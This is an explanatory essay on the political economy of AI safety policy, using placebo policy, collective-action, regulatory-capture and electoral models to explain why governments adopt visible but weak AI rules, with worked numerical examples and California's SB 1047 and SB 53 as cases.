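# Why Governments Choose Visible AI Safety Measures over Effective Ones

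## What makes a safety measure performative rather than protective

AI safety measures are the steps governments take, or say they take, to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as laws, executive orders, codes of conduct, testing offices and agreements with companies. Some lower the chance that anyone gets hurt, while others mainly show that the government has noticed a problem. Political scientists have studied measures of the second kind in other fields since at least 1960, and most of the ideas that people now apply to AI come from that work.

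A government worried that a chatbot might help somebody make a poison could invite the heads of several companies to the capital to sign a pledge to develop AI responsibly. It could instead fund an office of forty chemists and engineers to test each new chatbot before release, with the power to hold it back until the company fixes the problems they find. The signing would lead the evening news, but in a good year voters would hear nothing about the office's work.

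A performative safety measure mainly shows concern or toughness and does little to reduce risk. A protective measure lowers the probability or severity of harm compared with what would have happened without it. Both definitions depend on a measure's effects, so a pledge can be performative even if the minister behind it sincerely believes in it. A highly visible measure can still be protective, as seat-belt laws are. Because protection is judged against what would have happened anyway, a rule that requires what every company already does adds no protection, even with perfect compliance.

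Anyone who calls a safety measure performative or protective needs to support the label with evidence, because people can dispute it just as they dispute whether a policy succeeded or failed. Bovens and 't Hart (2016), in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, argue that "success" and "failure" are labels that observers and interested parties attach to a policy, not properties of the policy itself. Howlett, Ramesh and Wu (2015), in *Understanding the persistence of policy failures*, accept that people dispute such labels but think outsiders can still check many of the underlying claims, such as whether the policy achieved its original objective or whether the problem has receded.

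### Edelman, Schneier and the placebo

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the distinction its academic form in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960). He separated the resources a group may want from government, meaning goods or freedom to act, from the symbols it may want, which suggest that the government has suppressed a threat. A group that receives the symbols may stop pressing its demands without receiving the resources.

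Edelman's best example, in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), is the price of gas and electricity. He argued that if private utilities raised their rates every year or two on their own authority, customers would demand tight regulation or public ownership, but that few protest when a state commission approves identical rises. Economists had concluded that the utility laws did little to keep rates low, yet politicians still won votes by promising to strengthen them. Edelman attributed this to widespread anxiety combined with ambiguity. Consumers feared concentrated economic power and could not tell which price ceilings protected them and which exploited them, so they were eager to believe that a well-publicised commission did its job. By contrast, people in a poor neighbourhood who want a traffic light know whether they got one. AI safety is much more like utility rates,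 because many people worry and very few can judge whether a given rule would work. Edelman added that political symbols need not be deliberately deceptive, and that the most powerful ones come from people who believe in them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier coined "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without significantly improving security, as Glaskowsky (2008) recalls in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*. Schneier's examples in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) include guards who check photo identification in office lobbies and the National Guard troops posted in US airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks. He contrasts these with investigation, intelligence and emergency response. British police caught the plotters who meant to blow up airliners with liquid explosives through ordinary detective work, which would have succeeded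 whatever target or explosive the plotters had picked. Such work makes poor television, and Schneier complains that it does not help politicians "come re-election time".

Policy scholars usually compare performative measures to placebos. McConnell, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, argued in 2020 that governments often fall into a "policy trap", in which people expect more of them than they can deliver. In his view, the least risky way out is often a placebo policy, which shows that the government has something in place but doesn't address the deeper causes of the problem. His main example is the "Drugs Tsar" whom Tony Blair's government appointed in Britain in 1998.

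*Punishment as Placebo* (Evans, 2025), which applies the placebo metaphor to mass imprisonment, sets out a medical distinction between pure and impure placebos. A pure placebo contains no active ingredient, while an impure one contains an active ingredient at too low a dose to help, or without proof that it treats the illness in question. Few AI rules are pure placebos. The ones that critics attack usually contain some real duty to test, publish or report, and the dispute is over whether that duty is strong enough.

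Companies can also make a safety measure performative when they implement it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, uses the term "symbolic compliance" for firms that adopt the committees, paperwork and review processes a regulator expects without materially changing what they do. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) gives as typical examples advisory committees with no veto, ethical principles that nobody enforces, and governance staff who sit apart from operational decisions. It also proposes that regulatory pressure makes such structures grow faster than real control, a hypothesis it leaves for others to test.

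### Four AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers often define it by computing power. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

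SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies and mitigates catastrophic risks and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

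An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is a common type in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful output. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the practice and found serious disagreement about what the term covers. They think red-teaming can be useful, but that officials and companies who offer it as a cure for every risk come close to security theatre.

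In a third-party audit, someone outside the company checks its systems or conduct, regardless of who pays. Audits vary widely in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades them by level of assurance. It also considers it a risk for the audited company to pay, and calls for alternatives.

### The four-question test

Direct proof that a measure reduced harm is rare, so evaluators have to judge a measure by how it operates. The main questions are whether it changes behaviour, whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether a breach has consequences, and whether it addresses the way the harm would occur.

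Suppose a law requires a developer, before releasing a frontier model, to publish a statement that it has evaluated the model's ability to help make biological weapons.

The rule that companies publish a statement about their safety evaluations may change some behaviour. A company that already runs these evaluations only adds a page to its website, but a newcomer that had skipped them might now start. Outsiders can verify very little, because they can see the statement but not the tests or results. Breaking the rule has no consequences, since the legislature set no penalty and assigned no agency to check compliance.

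The rule does worst on the last question. To cause the harm, someone with bad intentions has to reach the model, ask it for help, get useful answers and act on them. Publishing a statement about testing stops none of those steps. A developer could discover that its model gives excellent advice on growing pathogens, truthfully publish that it had evaluated the model, and release it the same day.

An amended rule could require the developer to give its results to a regulator, have independent testers repeat a sample of the evaluations, and let the regulator fine the company or block the release if the model passes a set danger level. This version does well on all four questions for models that a company runs on its own servers, but it does nothing about a thief who copies the weights. Most protective measures likewise protect against some routes to harm and leave others open.

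Measures based on a mistaken picture of the harm also fail on the fourth question. Maeda and Buening (2026) make this complaint in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* about measures for chatbots that imitate human companions. They argue that the harm grows with the user's attachment, which the product is designed to create, so disclosures and technical fixes treat the design as a malfunction. Their argument is theoretical and they don't measure the harm, but anyone proposing to require a label on such a chatbot would have to answer it.

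*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop where practitioners sorted legal requirements by impact and effort. They rated human oversight and telling users that they are dealing with an AI as high in impact. They placed technical documentation and formal risk management, which mainly serve auditors and regulators, in a quadrant labelled "Money Pit". Yet outsiders need documentation to check a system. Staff who see a requirement as box-ticking may be right that it does nothing for the product but wrong that it does nothing for safety, so their opinion is weaker evidence about safety than about the product. New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Local Law 144, is a test of relying mainly on a published audit.

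### Why people judge by activity

This kind of test is needed because the results of a safety measure are hard to see when the disaster it is meant to prevent is rare.

Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a good measure cuts that to 1%. Over a four-year term, the country avoids disaster 92% of the time without the measure (0.98^4) and 96% of the time with it (0.99^4). A voter who starts out thinking the measure is equally likely to work or do nothing should, after four years without a disaster, put the chance that it works at 51%. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 295 disaster-free years in a row. If a disaster does happen, as it does in about 4% of terms even with the measure, the same voter should instead lower the chance from 50% to roughly one in three, although the measure works.

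*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) reports about 233 abductions of babies from US hospitals over 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, or one abduction per 375,000 births. A hospital with 4,000 births a year would expect one abduction every 94 years, so neither its managers nor the parents can tell from its record whether electronic ankle tags prevent abductions.

So people judge safety measures by the activity they can see. The HKS Student Review's *Why We Keep Doing Things We Know Don't Work* argues that policymakers rarely face feedback that holds them accountable for the true impact of their decisions, and that intuitive ideas often beat ideas backed by evidence. Tests can partly solve this by revealing many failures long before a disaster. Undercover teams can carry dummy weapons through airport screening, and testers can attack an AI model a thousand times in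 a week. But someone has to pay for the tests and publish the results, and the officials who announced the measure have the least to gain from a bad result.

### Three explanations for a measure that does not work

A government may adopt an ineffective measure out of political cynicism, but also because its capacity to govern is limited or its knowledge is uncertain. These explanations match a division that Howlett and colleagues draw in the literature on why policies keep failing.

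Officials may not have known what works. *Why is health improvement policy so difficult to secure?* attributes the gap between what governments say and do about prevention to policymakers' limited time and attention, which lead them to rely on shortcuts. It does not assume bad faith. Honest error is also a plausible explanation in AI, where the technology changes within months. If officials made an honest mistake, the record should show that experts were divided at the time, that officials asked for evaluations of their measure, and, most importantly, that they changed it when the evidence came in.

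A safety measure may also fail to protect people because the agency lacked the capacity to carry it out. Howlett (2007), in *Policy Analytical Capacity as a Source of Policy Failure*, argues that governments need a fairly high level of analytical skill just to avoid common mistakes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* finds the same danger in companies, where rules turn into paperwork without the capacity to carry them out. If capacity is the cause, the same legal text should work better under a well-staffed regulator than under a poorly staffed one, and results should improve when funding increases.

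The third explanation is that incentives rewarded appearance. The signs are that officials received warnings and set them aside, an affordable alternative was available, enforcement clauses were removed from a bill that kept its title, and there was no plan to collect data. Bandau's *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle* describes one version, in which politicians push a deficient proposal onto the agenda because it is popular or fits their ideology, override technical and legal reservations, and later find that they cannot deliver. Its example is Germany's failed road charge.

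These explanations overlap. Capacity is partly a political choice, since a legislature can create an agency and then refuse to fund it. McConnell's policy trap needs both weak capacity and strong pressure to act, and Tenbensel's *Placebo policies won't fix crises* uses the same pairing for health policy in New Zealand. None of the three explanations covers the possibility that officials understood the stronger measure, could have carried it out, and judged its drawbacks too great. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes most states as more worried about regulating AI too much than too little, for fear that innovation will go elsewhere. A weak rule adopted for that reason is a policy judgement, but it becomes performative when its sponsors present it as strong.

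The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More research helps officials who did not know which measures work, and a bigger budget helps an agency that could not act. Neither does much to change the behavior of a politician who gains from the announcement alone.

### The case for visible measures

Some visible measures deserve a defence even when they prevent little, and the best-known defence comes from Schneier himself. He wrote in 2007 that security is both a reality and a feeling, and that people can feel safer or less safe than they are. New mothers fear abduction far more than the figures warrant, so a cheap ankle tag on the baby that lets them relax does some good. A poisoner with a syringe can defeat tamper-resistant medicine packaging, but the packaging calmed a panic in the 1980s and brought public fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. Schneier even thought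 that posting the airport troops without bullets was probably right. Two years later he again listed the troops as theatre, and recommended that leaders reassure people by acting unafraid.

The defence of security theatre as reassurance holds only if people are more frightened than the facts justify. Anyone can look up how often babies are abducted, but there is no agreed rate for severe harm from AI. That risk may be rising as the models improve, so a reassuring measure could easily leave the public calmer than it should be. Schneier thinks politicians and companies usually use theatre this way. Such measures also don't reliably reassure people. Evans, who takes the placebo value of punishment seriously, cites a 2022 study by Andrea Corradi and Eric Baumer in which higher imprisonment did not make Americans less afraid of crime.

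In *Symbolic Policy*, Boussaguet and Faucher (2024) object that scholars since Edelman have treated symbolism as a trick, when a policy can both solve a problem and change how people see it. Their example is the European welfare state after 1945, which cut mortality and also taught solidarity. This criticism is fair for some of the literature, but less so for Edelman's 1973 paper, which allowed for sincere symbols. It also does not change the definition of a performative measure, because a welfare state that saves lives is protective.

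The strongest argument for symbolic measures in AI is that they can lead to rules later. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models, and the governor vetoed it. According to the California Assembly, he then convened an expert working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. SB 1047 had put the subject on the agenda even though it never took effect. SB 53 was much narrower, and the Assembly's analysts described its approach as very light-touch. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care, beyond the transparency that the act requires.

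A weak AI law could either build support for a stronger one or use that support up. Edelman would have predicted the second. In his account, passing a pollution law gives worried people a sense of victory, and they stop pressing before anyone has found the money or the will to enforce it. Researchers could test this for AI by checking whether legislators come back in the years after enactment to add penalties, staff and inspections, and whether anyone is still asking them to.

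## Interest-group models of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Edelman thought worried citizens stop pressing for action once a law gives them a sense of victory. The economist Mancur Olson offered a reason why most of them never start. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the common belief that people who share an interest will act together to advance it. If campaigners win safer cars, every driver benefits, including those who gave the campaign nothing, so a self-interested driver does best by leaving the work to others. Olson concluded that even when every member of a large group agrees on a goal, the group will not act on it unless someone forces members to contribute or offers a separate reward to those who do.

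Small groups organise more easily because each member gets a larger share of whatever the group wins, one or two members may gain enough to pay for the whole effort, and a few members can reach an agreement more easily than many. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even after paying the entire cost alone. In an "intermediate" group no member would, but members notice when someone shirks, so the group may or may not organise. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one person has contributed.

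Olson thought most industries had few enough firms to be privileged or intermediate groups. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than twenty members. Of the 1,247 organisations in an official index of US lobbyists covering 1946 to 1949, 825 represented business. The large groups that do organise usually also sell something to their members. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and in Olson's view its political power was a by-product.

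### The $9 example

Suppose a binding rule on frontier models costs each of the five firms that build them $200 million a year, mostly through testing, security and delayed releases, and cuts the yearly chance of a $3 trillion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. The expected benefit is 0.001 × $3 trillion, or $3 billion a year, which is three times the firms' combined cost of $1 billion. That benefit comes to roughly $9 a year for each of about 340 million US residents.

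A $20 million campaign against the rule that lowers its chance of passage by 20 percentage points saves each firm an expected $40 million in the first year alone. Any one firm would gain by paying for the whole campaign, so the five are a privileged group and hardly need to coordinate.

A resident who wants the rule would gain only $9 a year from it. That resident might spend two hours reading the bill and writing to a legislator. If the letter raises the chance of passage by one in a million, it is worth about a thousandth of a cent a year to the writer. The residents could outspend the firms many times over by giving a dollar each, but a resident who gave nothing would get the same protection.

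Now suppose the official can instead offer a rule that requires each firm to publish a safety framework. It costs each firm $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.002 percentage points. The expected benefit is $60 million a year, or about 18 cents per resident. The benefits are six times the costs, compared with three times for the strict rule, so its sponsors can honestly call it efficient. But it leaves the country only $50 million a year better off, compared with $2 billion under the strict rule.

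Each firm saves $198 million a year if the weak rule passes instead of the strict one, and may well endorse the weak rule. The resident loses nearly $9 but would need technical knowledge to tell the two rules apart, since both have "safety" in the title. The official gets a signing ceremony with friendly executives and faces no campaign against the bill, so the weak rule can pass without anyone lying about it.

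Whether the strict rule is better depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the rule cut the risk by only 0.01 points, its benefit would be $300 million, well below its cost. The firms would then be right to oppose it, but they would lobby against it whether or not they were right.

### Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked how the politics of a policy depend on whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or on many. DeLong (1982) lists the four combinations in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*.

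| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers organise, the winners mostly do not |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the winners organise, the losers barely notice | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise |

A binding frontier-safety rule has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Wilson thought such policies sometimes pass, when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put opponents on the defensive. On his account, we would expect strong AI rules to pass mainly soon after a visible disaster.

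Wilson's scheme also applies after a rule passes because, as Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, it classifies changes in policy. Weakening the frontier rule later would be such a change. It would save five firms a great deal and cost everyone else a few dollars, which makes it a case of client politics. A rule that needed a crisis to pass can therefore lose its force after the crisis has faded, through an exemption or a budget cut that few voters hear about.

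The details of the rule can change its place in the table. If it requires third-party audits, the audit companies become a small group with a lot to gain, and they will lobby to keep it. The rule then has permanent defenders, but they profit from more audits whether or not the audits are good. DeLong also reports an objection by the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit. This is often true in AI, where a firm may not know whether a rule will cripple it or its competitors.

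According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson doubted that industry controls its regulators, and in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the idea. The resulting studies convinced him that it was too simple. Agencies struck him as defensive, and more afraid of scandal and ridicule than eager for power. An official at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dreads approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects. The official worries less about patients who died but might have lived if the agency had approved a drug sooner, because nobody can name them. An AI regulator with the same instincts might write many rules against harms that would embarrass it and few against the deadliest ones.

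### Stigler and Peltzman

Wilson was testing an idea from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now use the phrase "regulatory capture" for his argument that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase.

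Stigler started from the fact that the state, unlike firms, can coerce people. An industry may want the state to pay it subsidies, fix its prices, hold back substitutes for its products or keep out new competitors. He thought every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

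Stigler borrowed from Olson to explain why voters put up with this (ProMarket, 2021). Voters choose a representative once every few years on hundreds of issues at once, so they have little reason to learn about a policy that costs each of them a little. A politician who denies ten industries their favours will face ten well-funded enemies and cannot count on the public's gratitude. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and he thought an informed public vote would have rejected them.

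Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his prose suggested. He found that US states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways, which competed with trucks on short routes, ran longer hauls. That fits his theory well. But in his analysis of when states started licensing eleven occupations, more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant. A later appraisal in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming.

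Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, turned the argument into a formal model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In the model, the costs of using politics limit both the size of the winning group and how much it wins. The more an industry takes, the more opposition it provokes, and the more it must spend to quiet that opposition. So the regulator gives the industry part of what it wants, and stops where a further favour would lose as much support as it gains.

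Stigler's theory predicts that a frontier-safety rule will protect the largest developers from competition. A fixed compliance cost of $200 million a year is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but twice the revenue of a newcomer with sales of $100 million. Peltzman's theory predicts a rule stricter than the firms want and looser than an informed public would choose. But consumers in his model notice the prices they pay, whereas nobody notices a 0.1-percentage-point change in the risk of disaster. An official can therefore satisfy the public by announcing a rule that looks strict, while giving the firms most of what they want in its actual requirements.

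Under these theories, a rule that helps incumbents can still be useful. Peltzman's later view was less absolute than Stigler's. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of the FDA's testing requirements and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both impose costs that large companies bear more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed as a result, but such rules may still do more good than harm for health or safety. A rule for frontier AI could likewise protect the public while reducing competition.

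### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can leave a product less safe than no rule at all, whereas the weak rule in the $9 example is only a milder version of the strong one. The paper models a regulator and two companies, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

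The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The companies then bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, and then the specialist decides how much to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to *b₀*, and the specialist raises it from *b₀* to *b₁*. Buyers pay *r* × *b₁* for the finished product, and the developer takes a share *d* of that. The profits are:

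- Developer: *d r b₁* − *c₀ b₀²*
- Specialist: (1 − *d*) *r b₁* − *c₁* (*b₁* − *b₀*)²

The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the last.

Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1. If the companies split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, the developer invests up to 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

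Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the market already delivers. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.49. Doing so costs the specialist 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it still prefers complying to withdrawing. The developer also earns 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.49.

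The drop can be larger. With the same numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 cuts it by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer still earns more by investing as before.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful safety floor exists whenever costs are quadratic, the developer and the specialist each get a share of the revenue, and the floor applies only to the specialist. A floor does harm if it is below the level of safety there would be without regulation and the developer earns more by letting the specialist barely comply than it would with no floor. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows.

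The developer's profit in the example rises by almost a third, while the specialist's falls almost to zero. A large developer would therefore have good reason to lobby for a weak rule on the companies that use its AI models, and officials could present the rule as a crackdown on risky uses of AI. The example does not include lobbying, since the regulator just announces a number.

Rules on both companies work much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist, the product's safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have achieved this by promising each other to invest more, because once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would gain by cutting back. The rule makes the promise binding, which gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation.

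How widely these results apply depends mostly on whether buyers pay more for a safer product, as the model assumes. If they paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, and a minimum safety standard could not make things worse. Customers may well pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they have little reason to pay extra so that strangers face a lower risk of an engineered pandemic. The model also assumes that companies always obey the rule or leave the market, and that the developer's safety work carries through fully to the finished product. The results are a reason for caution about laws that regulate uses of AI but not the underlying models. They give no reason to expect that a law like SB 53, which binds developers, will backfire. Laufer and colleagues do not test their prediction on real companies.

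### Would firms capture an AI regulator?

Some critics accept most of Stigler's argument and conclude that governments should not create a special AI regulator. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes this case in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that a new agency would lack staff who understand the latest systems. Even good technical staff would not know how companies adjust their models in use or weigh one risk against another, because that knowledge is held within the firms. So the agency would ask the leading firms for help, and they would offer their own internal practices as the standard. Smaller rivals with different designs or less money would then struggle to comply.

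Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, attribute it to gaps in expertise, staff who move between agencies and companies, and industry's power over what gets discussed. A regulator of frontier AI would be unusually exposed to all of these, because a handful of firms would employ most of the people it needed to hire.

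Dickinson also gives examples of rules that hurt small companies. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and its rival Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any fixed threshold for a frontier model will cover more companies as the technology advances, including some too small to cope with the rules. Ball also considers a central regulator a poor choice on practical and political grounds, and proposes that competing private bodies oversee companies under government supervision.

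Dickinson's main case is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, threatened to put a strong privacy measure to a public vote. Legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off, and industry lobbyists, who preferred softening the bill to killing it, secured exemptions and favourable definitions. This looks like capture, but there would probably have been no act in 2018 without Mactaggart, who fits Wilson's description of the entrepreneur who acts for an unorganised public. Dickinson shows that Californians got less than voters wanted, but not that they got less than they would have had with no law.

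He would rather leave AI to the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which judges adapt case by case and no single industry can easily write for itself. This is a serious alternative for ordinary harms, but it works badly for the disaster in the $9 example, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and no company could pay $3 trillion. A firm worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent larger losses.

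Capture can also be partial. If the firms persuaded a regulator to adopt a rule half as effective as the strict one, residents would still gain $1.5 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of keeping out competitors, which Dickinson does not estimate for AI.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, also assume that firms are self-interested, but worry that firms will use safety technology to keep regulators away. They borrow two ideas from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing software evaded copyright law. Firms can use technology to avoid existing laws or to influence future ones. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, for instance, Google urged it to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies and noted that using them would make it hard to give officials direct access to datasets.

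Safety evaluations can serve the second purpose. In its 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic cited the "nascency" of AI evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had urged the US government in 2023 to focus on maturing such evaluations. Yew and Judge argue that this framing makes companies the leading technical authorities and steers officials towards voluntary standards.

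They do not claim that the technologies protect no one, and their evidence is mostly company statements. These statements show that the argument for patience suited the firms, but not whether officials would otherwise have passed stronger rules. The argument may also have been correct, since Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found little agreement about what red-teaming means. One way to tell whether a company's plea for patience is sincere or tactical is to ask the company what evidence would end the wait.

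Dickinson disagrees with Yew and Judge less about the firms than about whether a government can learn enough to check them. If officials don't learn enough, industry practice becomes law when they regulate and a voluntary standard when they don't. The argument for creating a regulator is therefore much stronger if legislators also fund technical staff who can challenge companies' claims.

### When AI firms disagree

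AI companies often disagree, and some ask for regulation, whereas in the simple version of the theory five firms all fight the same rule. Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. AI money has also gone to rival super PACs, the US political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

Unequal costs explain some of the split. Suppose one of the five firms already spends $150 million a year on the tests that the strict rule would require. The rule would cost it $50 million and each of its competitors $200 million, so that firm might benefit overall. A firm may also want the binding promise that Laufer and colleagues describe, because it would invest more in safety if it knew that others had to do the same. Its leaders may also fear the disaster, which would hurt them and their industry as well as everyone else.

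A company might publicly endorse regulation for any of these motives, so the clauses it fights for are better evidence of which one it has. A firm that mainly wants to keep out rivals should favour licences and rules with high fixed costs. One that wants to make a binding promise should ask for inspections and penalties that apply to itself. One that mostly wants credit should prefer duties it already meets, with no penalties.

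Olson's theory also has trouble explaining why advocates for AI safety organise, since each stands to gain only $9 from the strict rule. To someone who cares about everybody's benefit, however, a one-in-a-million chance of securing $3 billion for the country is worth $3,000, which justifies spending two hours on a letter. Olson knew that his theory was of little use for studying philanthropic groups and set them aside. Foundations and volunteers can therefore represent a diffuse interest to some extent, though they answer to their donors and may not want what the wider public wants.

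Small groups do not win every kind of fight. Olson observed that individual industries kept getting tariffs and tax loopholes while business as a whole failed to stop welfare laws and progressive taxation. An industry was usually the only organised force on a narrow question, but on questions that divided the country it faced trade unions and other large organisations. A frontier-safety rule could become either kind of question. While it is a technical bill in committee, the five firms may be the only participants who have read it. If it becomes an election issue, officials also have to think about what voters will notice.

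## Models of elections and visible action

Officials who want to stay in office need voters to associate them with something voters like. In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew assumed that members of the US Congress care only about re-election, and concluded that they would spend much of their time advertising their names, taking positions and claiming credit. Claiming credit means acting so that voters believe the official is personally responsible for something they like.

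Credit claiming works best for benefits that one person could plausibly have delivered, such as a new bridge in a legislator's district. No legislator can show how much they contributed to preventing a pandemic. Position taking is even easier, because a legislator can please voters by backing a bill with "safety" in its title whether or not it passes or works.

Mayhew assumed that voters notice when legislators claim credit. Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, tested this using 14 years of emails and social media posts by members of Congress. The members who claimed the most credit were also the most effective lawmakers, and in an experiment, people who read such claims thought better of the legislator. But members who claimed more credit did not have higher approval among their constituents, probably because only about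 1% to 5% of constituents subscribe to a member's newsletter or follow the member online.

So routine claims seldom reach voters, and an official who wants voters to notice needs an event the news will cover, such as a summit or a signing. Simas and colleagues also suggest that legislators may be addressing other audiences, such as organised interests, the media and fellow politicians. Some of those audiences can tell a strong AI bill from a weak one. A legislator who wants specialists' respect therefore has some reason to write a good bill, though the best-funded specialists work for the companies the bill would regulate.

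The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that officials care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. He listed tactics officials use to avoid blame, including passing a decision to somebody else, finding a scapegoat and joining the popular side at the last moment. Officials who set up an expert commission on AI may sincerely want advice, but the commission also gives them someone to blame if things go wrong.

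### One protective measure over a two-year term

Voters learn even less from two years without a disaster than from four. Suppose a protective measure cuts the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of no disaster over a two-year term then rises from about 98% to about 99%. A voter who starts out 50% confident that the official adopted the measure should be only about 50.25% confident after two years without a disaster.

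Suppose 90% of officials who take the danger seriously would hold a signing ceremony, and so would 60% of those who don't. A voter who sees the ceremony should raise their estimate of the chance that the official is serious from 50% to 60%. That ten-point increase is about forty times as large as the increase from two years of successful protection.

If voters always remove the incumbent after a disaster, the protective measure lowers the official's chance of losing office this way from 2% to 1%. An official who cares only about staying in office will drop the measure if the industry's campaign against it would reduce the chance of re-election by more than one percentage point.

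A pledge can protect an official's position nearly as well as a measure that halves the risk of disaster. Suppose the pledge prevents nothing, but 40% of officials who signed one stay in office after a disaster because they can say that they acted. If the chance of disaster is 2%, the pledge adds 0.8 percentage points to an official's chance of staying in office, compared with one point for the measure that halves the risk, and no company campaigns against the pledge. These numbers are invented, and a larger chance of disaster would change the official's choice, as would a real concern for the public.

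### Spending that voters see before they vote

Economists found a similar distortion in budgets. In William Nordhaus's model of the political business cycle (1975), a government stimulates the economy before an election so that voters enjoy low unemployment, and leaves the inflation until afterwards. The strategy keeps working on voters with short memories.

Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1990 that governments can favor visible spending even when voters are not gullible. In his model, voters understand the incumbent's incentives but cannot directly see how competent the incumbent is. They see some kinds of spending at once but learn about investment only after the election. A competent government can afford more visible spending without raising taxes, so before the vote it shows its competence by spending heavily on what voters can see and cutting investment. Voters correctly infer that the government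 is competent, but they still end up with too little investment. An AI testing laboratory is an investment in this sense because its staff take years to hire and train.

In *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, Mani and Mukand (2007) model a government that provides two public goods to voters who judge its ability by the results. Each result depends on the government's ability, the resources it puts in and luck, but voters see only the results. Luck plays a larger part in the second good, so voters can infer less about the government from it. If the variance of luck is nine times as large for the second good, rational voters will give the first good nine times as much weight when they judge the government. If costs also rise with the square of effort, the government will put nine times as much effort into the first good, even if voters value the two equally.

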